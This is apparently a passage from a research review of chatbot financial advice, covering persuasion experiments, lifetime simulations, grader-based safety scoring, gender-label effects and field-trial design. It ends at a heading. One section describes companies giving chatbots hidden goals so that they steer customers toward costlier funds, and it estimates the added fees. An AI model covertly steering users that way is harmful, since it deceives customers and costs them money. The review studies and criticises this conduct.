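Persuasion can also help investors. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) used GPT-4o to challenge ten common misconceptions in three experiments with American full-time workers. The misconceptions included the beliefs that actively managed funds tend to earn higher returns and that commission-free trading costs nothing. Participants rated their agreement with each one from −100 to 100, and the chatbot then discussed the misconception they held most strongly.

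In the first experiment, agreement with the misconception fell by about 30 points more than agreement with a neutral opinion, such as "cats are better pets than dogs." Average agreement with the misconception moved close to zero, so people became unsure instead of adopting the opposite view.

The change was still visible ten days later, but only 114 of 278 people returned for the follow-up. The follow-up also had no comparison group of people who hadn't had the corrective conversation. Because the researchers picked each person's most extreme answer, some of the decline would probably have happened without the conversation.

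The second experiment tested whether the chatbot's instructions mattered. Researchers told one version to persuade participants that the statement was wrong, using arguments from finance professors, and another to discuss the belief neutrally. Other participants wrote down their own reasons for the belief or did an unrelated task. The persuading chatbot reduced agreement by 49 points more than the unrelated task did, while the neutral one had no detectable effect on average agreement.

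The neutral chatbot also left more people surer of their misconception. After talking to it, 28% had moved at least 5 points further towards the misconception, compared with 11% after the unrelated task and about 20% after writing down their reasons. Ross and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that discusses a belief without challenging it makes the belief seem reasonable. When they asked GPT-4o about the statements directly, it answered inconsistently and, on average, agreed with several of the misconceptions.

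This is a warning for banks that want a chatbot to stay neutral, but it doesn't show how an ordinary chatbot behaves, because the researchers had told this one not to change anyone's mind. The version told to persuade was also the only one given the professors' arguments and, according to the paper, the only one that held a conversation of several turns.

The 49-point figure is too high because the researchers excluded people who sent fewer than three relevant messages, but only from the group with the persuading chatbot. That group shrank from 185 to 144. If the chatbot had no effect on the 41 people excluded, the average effect would be about 38 points, which is still large.

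The same problem seriously weakens the third experiment. Chatbots changed people's minds by 54 points when they matched the user's financial knowledge and by 26 when they talked down to them, but the rule about relevant messages excluded 55% of the first group and 16% of the second. If the excluded people hadn't changed their minds at all, the averages would be about 25 and 22 points. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that the advantage of matching could come largely from which participants the researchers kept.

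All three experiments measured what people said they believed. Someone who now doubts that active funds earn more may still leave their pension in one.

### What follows for services paid by product providers

A company that profits from a particular fund has a strong incentive to give its chatbot a hidden goal. Suppose 1,000 customers each invest £20,000 and choose between two funds that are identical except that one costs 0.5 percentage points more a year. If a chatbot raised the share choosing the expensive fund by 29 points, as in the experiment, customers would together pay about £29,000 more a year in fees. A company that uses commissions has to pay advisers for each sale, but it could apply the same written instruction to every chatbot conversation at almost no extra cost.

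Disclosing the company's interest probably wouldn't prevent most of this steering. Greubel and colleagues propose that firms and regulators screen for dominated recommendations. A firm could then recommend the worse of two otherwise equivalent products only if it documented why a particular client needed it. This rule would be easy to check but would miss many conflicts of interest. An actively managed fund that costs more than an index fund isn't strictly dominated, because it might earn more in some years. In the DeepMind task, neither fund dominated the other.

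US and EU rules already restrict some of this conduct. In the United States, brokers can't satisfy Regulation Best Interest through disclosure alone, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has said that recommending the more expensive of two otherwise equal products breaches it. EU investment law requires firms to act in the client's best interest when their chatbot uses a person's circumstances to recommend a specific fund, but the law may not apply when the chatbot recommends only a provider. The EU's AI Act generally requires companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI, but not whose interests it serves.

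The experiments can't show how often companies steer customers this way, because the researchers wrote the chatbots' instructions in each one. In the book experiment, chatbots that only listed sponsored titles first, with neutral descriptions, sold barely more of them than the search page did (27% versus 22%). The large effect appeared when the researchers told the chatbots to persuade.

Bank of America's assistant Erica has served nearly 50 million users, but Greubel and colleagues note that it uses predefined responses, not generative AI. Salvi and colleagues report that major companies are already experimenting with sponsored content in AI conversations. An audit like the one in Boston could test a commercial chatbot by presenting it with the same client many times and checking whether it recommends products more often when they earn the company more.

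A chatbot can also mislead people when nobody has told it to. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) found that when a chatbot misunderstood an investor's preferences, it steered the investor towards unsuitable assets. It also found that investors couldn't necessarily recognise good advice.

Real customers can protect themselves by getting a second opinion, an option the experiments left out. When Greubel and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini the same fund problem with a neutral prompt, it identified the better fund 99% of the time. An investor who checked the bank's recommendation with an independent chatbot would usually have found the mistake, if they entered the fees and their contribution correctly.

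## Judging a chatbot's advice without observing anyone follow it

The pension and fund experiments needed hundreds or thousands of people to react to a chatbot's advice. Testing the advice alone is much cheaper. A response-only evaluation, such as OpenAI's personal finance benchmark, scores an AI's answer without observing anyone who receives it. In a context-aware evaluation, the grader also sees the user's circumstances, so the same answer can score well for one person and badly for another. Researchers can also simulate what would happen to people who followed the advice. These methods make different assumptions about the user.

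| Method | Information about the user | What the user does with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Grading without context | Only what the question contains | Unobserved; the grader imagines a typical user |
| Context-aware grading | A detailed profile, including facts missing from the question | Unobserved; the grader imagines this particular user |
| Simulated lifetimes | Age, income, employment and savings | Follows every recommendation in full, every year |

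### The same answer for people in different circumstances

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested financial and health advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then leading models. They used GPT-4o to turn Reddit posts into general questions and kept six on each of four financial themes: small investments, saving, debt, and large purchases such as a home.

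People who reported working in financial advice then invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. Each profile listed 14 facts, including income, debts, family, health and skill with technology. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems that made each other worse, such as unstable work, debt and little support. The researchers kept three profiles at each level for each theme, so the finance results are based on 36 fictional people.

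OpenAI's o3 graded every answer with and without the profile. It rated the likelihood of harm, the severity of harm and the adequacy of the safeguards from 1 to 7, then combined the ratings using written rules. For example, an answer likely to cause serious harm could score only 1 or 2 overall. On the final scale, 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". The table shows the average scores for financial advice.

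| Model | Without a profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |

Part of this pattern comes from the grading instructions. When o3 had a user's profile, the instructions let it score advice one point lower than the rules suggested for highly vulnerable users, and one point higher for users with strong resources. This could explain the whole gain of about 0.7 points for low-vulnerability users and just over half of the fall of 1.8 or 1.9 points for highly vulnerable ones. The researchers published their prompts, so anyone could rerun the grading without the two lines that allow these adjustments.

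In one case, the question was whether to save or invest a small inheritance. The answer recommended putting all the money in a high-yield savings account while deciding, then building an emergency fund and paying off expensive debt. It scored 5 when rated without a profile, but only 2 or 3 when rated for James, a fictional gig worker with two children, an income of $18,000, no savings and $3,500 of credit card debt. Kempermann and colleagues object that savings earn about 4% while the card charges more than 20%. Keeping $3,500 in savings instead of paying off the card would cost James at least $560 a year.

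How much harm this does depends on what James does next. If he pays off the card within a month, the delay costs him about $47. But the answer also recommends that people with irregular incomes save six to twelve months of expenses. If James did that first, a small inheritance would run out before he started paying off the debt. The answer ends with a question about high-interest debts, so a real user could have mentioned the card and received better advice. The grader had to guess what would happen next because the test stopped after one answer.

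### Adding personal details to the question

In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five facts from the profile to the question. They chose the facts by asking professionals which ones mattered most for safe advice, and chatbot users which ones they would be most likely to disclose. The choice between the two rankings made no significant difference, probably because they were similar. Both groups put income, debt and savings in the top three for every financial theme.

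When the question included five facts, the average gap between the scores with and without a profile shrank from 1.7–1.9 points to 0.7–0.9 for highly vulnerable users asking about money. Kempermann and colleagues conclude that realistic disclosure isn't enough. In finance, however, the remaining gap is smaller than the one point o3 could deduct for vulnerability, so most of it may come from the instructions. The evidence is stronger in health, where a gap of 1.3 or 1.4 points remained.

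### Can a model grade financial advice?

Kempermann and colleagues refined o3's instructions by reading its reasoning on trial cases, but they didn't compare its scores with those of financial advisers, which they call a fundamental limitation. They suggest that similar results across three chatbots and two subjects are preliminary evidence of reliability, but this evidence is weak because one biased grader would produce the same pattern every time.

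The grader could also be too insensitive to context. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as safety graders. The models could learn from new information, but were unlikely to change their evaluations when the context conflicted with their prior assessments. Such a grader might miss some reasons why ordinary advice is dangerous for an unusual client, and the true gap would then be wider than the measured one.

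Researchers can check a model grader against human judgments. *Fund2Persona* (2026) reports that model graders and human evaluators preferred the same piece of personalised financial advice 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Only five of the 15 evaluators worked in finance, though, and choosing the better of two answers is easier than judging whether either is safe. For *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers in China, experts revised the scoring guidelines before human raters and a model scored the same simulated conversations. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) recommends calibrating graders against human-rated examples and having experts recheck them periodically when the financial stakes are high.

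In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) applied Kempermann's rubric to real conversations instead of fictional clients. They used 15,555 health conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Their grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated about one in five as high-risk. When they also gave it what the user had revealed in earlier conversations, the share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. The effect of context is therefore less likely to be an artefact of invented profiles. But the grader was again a model, and the researchers had no record of whether anyone followed the advice or came to harm.

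Even if a grader always agreed with experts, its scores would still reflect the experts' guesses about what users do. Only trials that also follow the users can show whether those scores match results.

### Simulating a lifetime of advice

In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues simulate the financial results of following a chatbot's advice instead of using a grader. They asked 1,000 US adults to write three messages to a chatbot: a description of their finances, a request for spending advice and a request for investing advice. They kept the messages from 952 people. Only 34% of the descriptions mentioned a dollar amount, so many real users probably give less information than Kempermann's five-fact questions contained.

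The researchers then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 until death, at 89 at the latest. Their worked example shows how one year goes:

1. The simulated person is 26, earns $68,810 before tax and has $24,380 in savings and investments.
2. The program randomly picks messages written by someone of similar age, income and employment status. In this case the writer was 25 and wanted to go out more without sacrificing their savings. The program replaces the writer's age, income and savings with those of the simulated person.
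3. GPT-5.2 answers in up to 200 words. Here it recommends an emergency fund of three to six months' expenses, investing 15–25% of gross pay, and moving $300–600 a month into an account for fun.
4. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converts the answer into amounts: $44,378 to spend, $5,400 to add to safe savings and $12,445 to put into diversified share funds.
5. The program draws random changes in pay, employment and investment returns, which determine where the person starts the next year.

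The fourth step can introduce errors. GPT-5 Mini may have counted fun money as savings, since the $5,400 in safe savings equals a year of the $450 a month that the answer said to spend on fun. But the figure is also within $5 of what this person needed to complete an emergency fund of four and a half months' income, so it may be correct. Such mistakes probably don't explain the main results, which were similar when the researchers had GPT-5.2 give the amounts directly.

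A bigger assumption is that the simulated people do exactly what GPT-5.2 recommends. They never forget a transfer, overspend or sell in a panic, and they ask for new advice every year. Choukhmane and colleagues say their results show "the effect of following advice, not the effect of receiving advice".

### The life-cycle benchmark

To judge the resulting lives, the researchers compared them with a life-cycle model, a simulation of earning, saving, investing and spending over a lifetime that serves as a benchmark for good decisions. In a simplified form, the person in the model chooses how much to spend and how to invest so as to maximise

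$$E\left[\sum_t \beta^t\, p_t\, \frac{c_t^{\,1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

where *c*<sub>t</sub> is spending in year *t* and *p*<sub>t</sub> is the chance of being alive then. β measures patience, and γ measures how much the person dislikes risk and uneven spending. If γ is 2, for example, spending $40,000 in each of two years is better than spending $60,000 and then $20,000. The person should therefore save in good years and draw on the savings in bad ones.

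### What following the advice would improve

A third of the survey respondents owned no shares, and more than a fifth of every age group had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. In the simulation, almost everyone had passed $10,000 by age 30, and nearly everyone eventually owned shares. Simulated people held an average of about 65% of their wealth in equities, almost all in diversified funds, and that percentage fell with age after about 45. These simulated patterns all match the recommendations of life-cycle theory.

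Most of this improvement takes many years of following the advice. When the researchers applied GPT-5.2's advice once to the respondents' actual finances, the proportion owning shares rose by 5 to 10 percentage points and the average equity share rose by about 5 points. If people moved only two-fifths of the way towards the advice, as the Korean pension savers did, the average equity share would rise by about 2 points.

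The simulated people also had simpler finances than the respondents. They started without debts and couldn't borrow, and the simulation left out decisions about housing, insurance and credit. Some of the difference in savings may therefore have nothing to do with the advice. Giving the simulated people ordinary saving habits instead of GPT-5.2's advice would show how much. The simulation also treats a debt payment as spending and doesn't track what the person owes, so it can't be used to assess the kind of advice that James needed most.

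### Round numbers, job loss and rebalancing

GPT-5.2 relied on rules of thumb. In the simulation, 31% of the saving rates it recommended were multiples of 10%, and more than 98% of the retirement withdrawals it recommended were at most 4% of the person's assets. The 4% rule is a popular guideline for making savings last, but retirees in the life-cycle model almost always spend faster.

When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by roughly half, and they cut their spending by about as much. Those unemployed in their forties spent an average of about $21,500 a year, despite average savings of about $490,000. In the life-cycle model, people draw on their savings and their spending barely falls. The cuts were almost as sharp when the researchers told GPT-5.2 how much money the person had, so missing information doesn't explain them.

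The advice also rarely led to rebalancing. Suppose someone has $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds, and the shares rise by 20% while the bonds stay flat. Shares now make up 64% of the portfolio, and the owner would have to sell $4,800 of them to return to 60%. GPT-5.2 tended to recommend where to put new savings and to leave existing holdings alone, so the simulated portfolios drifted almost one-for-one with the market. An earlier study that Choukhmane and colleagues cite found that ordinary investors offset about half of this drift.

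A more detailed prompt helped with some of these problems. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 all the person's financial details and asked for professional life-cycle planning, it relied less on round numbers and recommended smaller spending cuts after a job loss, but it still didn't rebalance. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra had similar faults when they answered the respondents' own messages.

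Assuming that people follow advice fully also affects which advice looks faulty. The life-cycle model reproduces GPT-5.2's advice only with a β of 1.034, which means caring more about the future than the present. Apart from the chance of dying first, a year three decades away would count 2.7 times as much as this one. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 may recommend saving too much because people tend to fall short of their targets.

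Suppose someone saves 5% of their income and should save 12%. If they move 40% of the way towards any recommendation, advice to save 12% gets them to 7.8%, while advice to save 20% gets them to 11%. A simulation that assumes full compliance would rate the first recommendation higher, although the second brings this person closer to 12%.

### How little the advice adapts to the client

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested whether language models use the information they are given about a client. They gave GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 the profiles of 1,000 invented clients and a list of 20 investment products. They fitted statistical models to predict the recommended portfolios from the clients' characteristics, and measured how much each characteristic contributed to the predictions.

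Stated risk tolerance accounted for 88% of the predictive weight for GPT-4o's share allocations. It was still the most important characteristic for the full GPT-5.4, at 55%. Letting GPT-5.4 search the web reduced this to 51% but made different clients' portfolios more alike. Ross and Lo call this reliance on one or two characteristics "heuristic collapse". They conclude that current models are probably unsuitable as financial advisers, because an adviser should also consider whether a client can afford to take risks. For example, someone who calls themselves aggressive but needs the money in two years shouldn't hold mostly shares.

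A large weight on risk tolerance isn't necessarily a mistake, though. In Robert Merton's classic 1969 model, an investor who lives entirely on their investments should put this fraction of their wealth in shares:

$$\text{share of wealth in equities} = \frac{\text{expected return above the risk-free rate}}{\gamma \times \text{variance of returns}}$$

If stocks have an extra return of 6.4% and volatility of 20%, the optimal share in stocks is 80% for a client with a risk aversion (γ) of 2 and 32% for a client with a γ of 5. No other fact about the client matters unless they have future wages. Age and income then matter too, but Ross and Lo have no benchmark for how much they should matter.

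Their figures also depend on the clients they invented. They varied each characteristic almost independently of the others, which helps separate the effects but produces some very unusual clients. They didn't test human advisers in the same way. The simulated lifetimes give a somewhat better picture of how advice adapts. GPT-5.2 recommended fewer shares to older people and cut its recommended saving rate by about 10 percentage points when a message mentioned financial hardship.

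### Different advice for different groups

Choukhmane and colleagues also ran separate simulations with messages from different groups of respondents. The simulated people faced the same wages, job losses and market returns each time, so only the messages and GPT-5.2's replies differed.

| Who wrote the messages | Difference in wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People who missed at least one of five financial literacy questions, compared with those who missed none | 4.1% less ($46,000) | 1.6 percentage points less in equities |
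| People who hadn't recently used AI for financial advice, compared with those who had | 5.7% less ($100,000) | Lower saving |
| Women, compared with men | 4.1% less ($60,000) | 2.9 percentage points less in equities |

A smaller balance isn't always a worse result. Messages from men and women led to almost the same amount of saving, so the extra wealth from the men's messages came mostly from taking more risk. The gap linked to AI experience is more worrying because the smaller balances came from saving less.

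To find out why women's messages led to lower recommended equity shares, the researchers took the 83% of respondents' messages that didn't reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". Messages written by women reduced the recommended change in the diversified equity share by 0.96 percentage points when the label was the same, and the female label reduced it by another 0.54 points when the message was the same.

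About two-thirds of the difference came from what people wrote and one-third from how GPT-5.2 treated the label. These estimates are imprecise, and a rough calculation from their standard errors puts the label's part between about a fifth and a half. Men wrote more about shares and investment strategies, while women wrote more about debt and safe savings products. Recommending fewer shares to someone worried about debt may be good advice, but the label effect is harder to defend because the messages were otherwise identical.

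The split applies to a single year's advice when the user states their gender. MIT Sloan's press release about the research, *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026), wrongly presents the split as a breakdown of the $60,000 wealth gap. Choukhmane and colleagues warn against that reading because the effects of one year's advice aren't directly comparable with differences that build up over a lifetime.

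Racial labels had no detectable effect. Names or dialect might still affect the advice, because developers are less likely to have trained a model to treat them neutrally than an explicit statement such as "I am Black".

Other chatbots may also treat groups differently. In a study described in the University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*, researchers gave seven chatbots the same three scenarios, changing only the person's race and gender. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans, while Claude recommended $37,500 for everyone. All seven recommended withdrawing 4% a year in retirement.

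Small differences between individual answers are weak evidence of bias, because chatbots give the same person different answers to the same question. When Choukhmane and colleagues sent GPT-5.2 identical messages five times, its recommended equity share typically had a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points, roughly 12 times the effect of the gender label. A woman who asked once could not tell whether her gender had affected the answer, but a regulator could find out by sending the same question thousands of times with different labels.

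## Trials that measured both the advice and what happened to the person

To find out whether chatbot answers that score well also lead to good results for users, researchers have to measure both. Three trials, on savings accounts, personal problems and medical symptoms, come close to doing this. In each, the AI did well on at least one test of its output, but the people who used it did no better than a comparison group. Only the savings trial was about money, and its participants chose an account for an imaginary saver.

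### Choosing a savings account

*Money Talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025) reports on two pilots at the FCA. In the first, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote simple definitions of 241 finance and economics terms. FCA staff rated the definitions from 1 to 5 for accuracy, misinformation, jargon and the quality of the example. Averaged over the four criteria, just over 90% of scores were 4 or 5.

The researchers also used software to score the definitions for reading difficulty and for similarity to a human-written version. Neither score was meaningfully related to the staff's overall ratings. Staff gave low marks to some very readable definitions because the examples were childish or unrealistic. One definition compared an annuity to a birthday cake spread out over time, which leaves the reader to work out how the comparison applies to money.

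The second pilot tested savings guidance on 9,305 UK adults. They played a saver who had an emergency fund, could put away £200 a month, wouldn't need the money for a year and wanted the best interest rate on cash. They had to choose one of four types of account, and the right answer was a regular saver account. Ahmed and colleagues randomly gave each participant a question-and-answer page written by people, the same page plus a chatbot, or only the chatbot. A language model had written the chatbot's text in advance, and participants could click on three follow-up questions but couldn't type their own.

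| Result | Page only | Page and chatbot | Chatbot only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the chatbot | – | 58% | 74% |
| Chose the right account | 49% | 48% | 37% |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 85% | 85% | 83% |

Adding the chatbot to the page made no detectable difference. Replacing the page with the chatbot reduced correct choices by 12 percentage points, with a rough 95% range of 10 to 14.

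Part of the reason is that 26% of the chatbot-only group never opened the chatbot and so saw no guidance, but this probably explains only about half of the fall. If those people had guessed among the four accounts, and everyone else had chosen as well as the people with the page, 43% would have been right. Even among people who clicked on at least one follow-up question, who were probably more interested than average, only 40% chose correctly.

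People with only the chatbot could answer questions about the accounts almost as well as the others but were much worse at choosing an account, so a comprehension test alone would have missed most of the problem. Asking people what they thought of chatbots would have been misleading, because those who had one were more likely to say they would consider using one for financial decisions in future.

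The pilots can't show whether the staff's ratings predict consumers' choices, because staff rated definitions while consumers read savings guidance. The researchers had, however, informally checked that guidance for accuracy and relevance. The chatbot differed from the page in wording and layout. A live chatbot that answers people's own questions might do better. Every group had access to some guidance, so the result doesn't mean that the chatbot was worse than no guidance.

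### Two or three weeks after a conversation

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested what people do after talking to an AI. A representative sample of 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o (the May 2024 version) for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. About 95% answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

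Among those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% reported following the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, whose chatbot had also made suggestions. People were about 8 percentage points more likely to report following advice about health than about careers. Money wasn't one of the available topics. The researchers didn't check what anyone had done.

The researchers judged almost all of the advice safe. They trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on ratings by clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors, and used it to block harmful replies before participants saw them. After reviewing the flagged replies by hand, they judged 0.09% of all replies potentially harmful.

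Even so, at the second survey, the people who had discussed a problem scored no better on an index of mood and well-being than the people who had talked about hobbies (estimated difference −0.02, 95% range −0.07 to 0.04). Such indexes usually have a standard deviation close to 1, so any benefit was probably small. But someone could get useful advice about a pay rise without scoring any better on a questionnaire about depression and anxiety. The trial also had no group that didn't talk to an AI.

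Nearly every reply passed, so the safety scores couldn't have distinguished the people who benefited from those who didn't. This result therefore doesn't show that the scores were wrong.

The researchers also randomly varied GPT-4o's instructions. Telling it to give actionable advice slightly increased the number of concrete suggestions relative to the length of the conversation, but had no detectable effect on how many people followed them. Giving it the participant's personal details raised the share of participants who said they followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, without changing the number of suggestions. Grading the advice by its number of concrete suggestions would therefore have favoured the instruction that had no clear effect on behaviour.

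Participants' own ratings weren't much more useful. How safe, concrete or valuable they found the advice didn't predict whether they followed it once the researchers accounted for how strongly they intended to follow it. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, chatbots shared more facts than human advisers and justified their recommendations more often. The chatbots didn't change how much people gave, though a grader reading the transcripts might well have preferred them to the human advisers.

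People who said they had followed GPT-4o's advice improved more than those who hadn't. This doesn't show that the advice worked, because people who followed suggestions about their hobbies improved at least as much. Those who follow advice may be more motivated to change their lives, or more inclined to give the answers they think researchers want.

A larger version of the trial, with 6,474 people in total, added Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3 Pro. According to Yamashita's 2026 report for ITmedia, a Japanese news site, between 74.6% and 79.3% of people who discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 55.4% of the control group. Again, there was no lasting gain in well-being.

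### People using a model that does well alone

The clearest comparison between a model's answers and its users' decisions comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked them to identify a possible condition and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any other source they chose. They also tested the models alone on the same scenarios.

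| Task | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a relevant condition | 94.9% correct | Under 34.5% correct |
| Choose the right course of action | 56.3% correct | Under 44.2% correct |

People with a model did no better on either task than people who used their own sources.

In conversations with participants, the models usually suggested at least one relevant condition, but less often than when they received the whole scenario. Participants then left many of those suggestions out of their final answers.

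The gap for the course of action was only around 12 percentage points, compared with 60. The models often recommended the wrong action even with complete information, so users had less good advice to lose. The smaller gap is more relevant to financial advice, which is mostly about what to do.

Finance differs from medicine in other ways. A patient may not know which symptom matters and has to put it into words, while a saver can upload a statement that shows the exact balance and interest rate. Many financial mistakes are also easier to reverse than a delay in calling an ambulance. But the medical trial stopped at the decision, and a saver who has decided still has to open the account and keep paying into it, so more of the benefit of good advice could be lost in finance.

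Evidence from real investment accounts is more encouraging. Besides the shift towards index funds, Baldinger estimated that investors' "return loss" fell by 0.43 percentage points after they chose to adopt the AI assistant, or about $430 a year on a $100,000 portfolio. Return loss is the expected return investors give up by holding a poorly diversified portfolio at a given level of risk. The figure is estimated from their holdings and doesn't measure money they actually gained. Still, it suggests that sound general advice can change what people hold when they ask about their own money.

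### How the better answer can have the worse effect

The average effect of offering people a chatbot's advice depends on who asks, who follows and what following does for them:

$$\text{expected effect per person} = \sum_i s_i\,p_i\,v_i$$

Here *i* stands for a type of user, such as people with expensive debts. *s*<sub>i</sub> is the share of the population who belong to that type and ask for advice, and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the chance that they follow it. *v*<sub>i</sub> is the value to them of what they then do, compared with what they would have done otherwise. The formula assumes that advice has no effect on people who don't follow it.

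An evaluation that grades only the responses can at best estimate *v*. Giving the grader a user's profile, as in the vulnerability study, helps show how *v* differs between users. The lifetime simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues estimates *v* in more detail but sets *p* to 1, which assumes everyone follows the advice. An article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business presents the simulation's results as a case for AI as a low-cost alternative to traditional advice, but that also depends on how many people would follow the AI.

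Suppose everyone asks the same question and a company has to choose between two answers. Answer A recommends a balanced portfolio of ten funds. It is worth $100 to anyone who follows it, but only 20% do. Answer B recommends one reasonable fund. It is worth $60, and 50% follow it.

$$A: 0.20 \times \$100 = \$20 \text{ per person} \qquad B: 0.50 \times \$60 = \$30 \text{ per person}$$

A grader who judges each answer by what it would be worth if followed would choose A, although B does more good. A does more good only if people follow it more than 60% as often as they follow B. Here, that means more than 30% of people would have to follow A.

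Similar answers may not often differ this much in how many people follow them. In the personal-advice trial, access to the user's details raised the share of people who followed the advice by about 4 percentage points. An answer written without those details would have needed to be worth only about 6% more to make up for being followed less often. Larger gaps are likely when one answer takes much more work to follow, as the German brokerage's long lists of trades did.

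The mix of users can even turn a benefit into a harm. Imagine that 90% of users have no debts and would gain $50 by following advice to build up savings first. The other 10% have expensive card debts and would lose $300. If everyone followed the advice, the average gain would be $15. But suppose the people with debts are more worried about money, so 60% of them follow it, compared with 30% of the rest:

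$$0.9 \times 0.3 \times \$50 + 0.1 \times 0.6 \times (-\$300) = \$13.50 - \$18 = -\$4.50$$

The average user now loses money on this advice, but would gain if everyone followed it. Testing the answer against detailed profiles would reveal the $300 loss, but not how often the people at risk would act on the advice.

Some features of an answer may help predict whether people follow it. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice when an AI justified it badly. A grader who marks down poor reasoning may therefore capture some of its effect on *p*. Simulated users are another cheap way to make predictions, but Bean and colleagues found that neither simulated patients nor standard tests of medical knowledge predicted the failures they saw with real people.

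It can also be hard to agree on *v*. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) analyses conversations from a randomised trial in which students and online participants reflected on their careers for ten days, either with a GPT-4o agent or in a journal. Those who used the agent ended up less committed to their career plans, which could be good or bad for them depending on how good their plans were.

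### When a score is enough

If similar people receive two answers and follow them at similar rates, the answer that helps its followers more on average also has the larger total effect, so an accurate score ranks the two correctly. When one answer recommends a dominated fund, the mix of users doesn't matter, because that fund is worse than the alternative for every buyer. How often people follow the advice still matters, because a slightly overpriced fund that people buy can be better for them than a cheaper one they never buy.

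Scores are most useful for advice that would harm anyone who followed it, such as a wrong deadline for a tax return. If *v* is negative for every type of user, the sum can't be positive, so a grader can reject the answer without knowing how many people would follow it.

Ahmed and colleagues consider ratings and automated scores a helpful first stage of testing, cheaper than a consumer trial but not a perfect substitute for one. Scoring is also faster. A company can score thousands of answers in a day and repeat the test whenever it changes the model, while GPT-4o was already 18 months old when Luettgau and colleagues published their first results.

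Researchers can also score advice that they couldn't ethically give to anyone. Without the filter in the personal-advice trial, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. The researchers could assess those replies without anyone having to follow them.

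## What a field study of AI financial advice would require

A field trial of AI financial advice would randomly vary how much AI advice people get about their own finances and then follow their real accounts. Baldinger's study of real accounts lacked random assignment, and the Korean pension experiment lacked real money.

Random assignment is especially important for advice on debt. People often seek debt relief because they have lost a job or had an unexpected bill, which also affects their finances afterwards. Dobbie and Song (2019), in *Targeted Debt Relief*, note that this biases comparisons with other borrowers and comparisons of the same borrower over time. Someone who asks a chatbot about debt a week after losing a job may well be worse off three months later even if the advice was excellent.

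### Whom to recruit and what to offer

A trial could recruit American employees who have recently joined a workplace pension plan. They have a real decision to make, some also have credit card debt, and the plan records what they do. After they agree to share their financial records, a computer would randomly assign each of them to one of four groups. Asking for consent first keeps the groups comparable, but the results then apply only to people willing to share their records.

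| Group | What the researchers offer | What a comparison with the chatbot group shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Nothing new | Whether the offer improves on what people already do |
| Plain information | A short written guide to the same decisions | Whether a conversation adds anything |
| Human adviser | Free sessions with an adviser who earns no commission | Whether a person does better, and at what extra cost |
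| Chatbot | A year's paid subscription, with help linking accounts | – |

The researchers can't stop the first three groups from using chatbots or assume how much they will use them. *The Data Gap in AI Financial Guidance Tools* (Coffey, Perera and Diaz, 2026) reports that 7% of US consumers in one 2025 survey used a chatbot for financial advice. In TD Bank's 2026 survey, 55% said they had asked one, according to American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice*. The trial therefore has to measure use in every group. If 65% of the chatbot group ask a chatbot about money and 40% of the ordinary-use group do so anyway, the offer has raised use by 25 percentage points. The trial can estimate the effect on those 25 in 100 people, but not on those who would have used a chatbot without the offer.

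This estimate also assumes that the offer affects people's finances only through the chatbot, which may not be true. An email offering a free subscription might remind someone to look at their pension, and a reminder can change behaviour by itself. *Behavioural messages amplify tax incentives* describes a trial with Estonia's finance ministry in which emails about tax benefits made people about 10% more likely to make a voluntary pension contribution. All four groups should therefore get the same pension reminder, and only the offer should differ.

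Researchers could instead randomise one feature, such as account linking or monthly follow-up messages, among people who already use a chatbot. If the feature were switched on by default, more people would probably use it, so the trial could be smaller, but it would measure only the effect of that feature.

To test whether graders' scores predict financial results, the researchers would also have to randomise the quality of the advice. Comparing users who got high-scoring answers with users who got low-scoring ones would be misleading, because people who describe their finances carefully tend to get better answers and may also manage money better. The researchers could randomly assign people to several chatbots with different average scores and check whether the higher-scoring ones led to better finances. A convincing test would need more than two chatbots, because two would give only one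 comparison.

### Recording the conversations and the accounts

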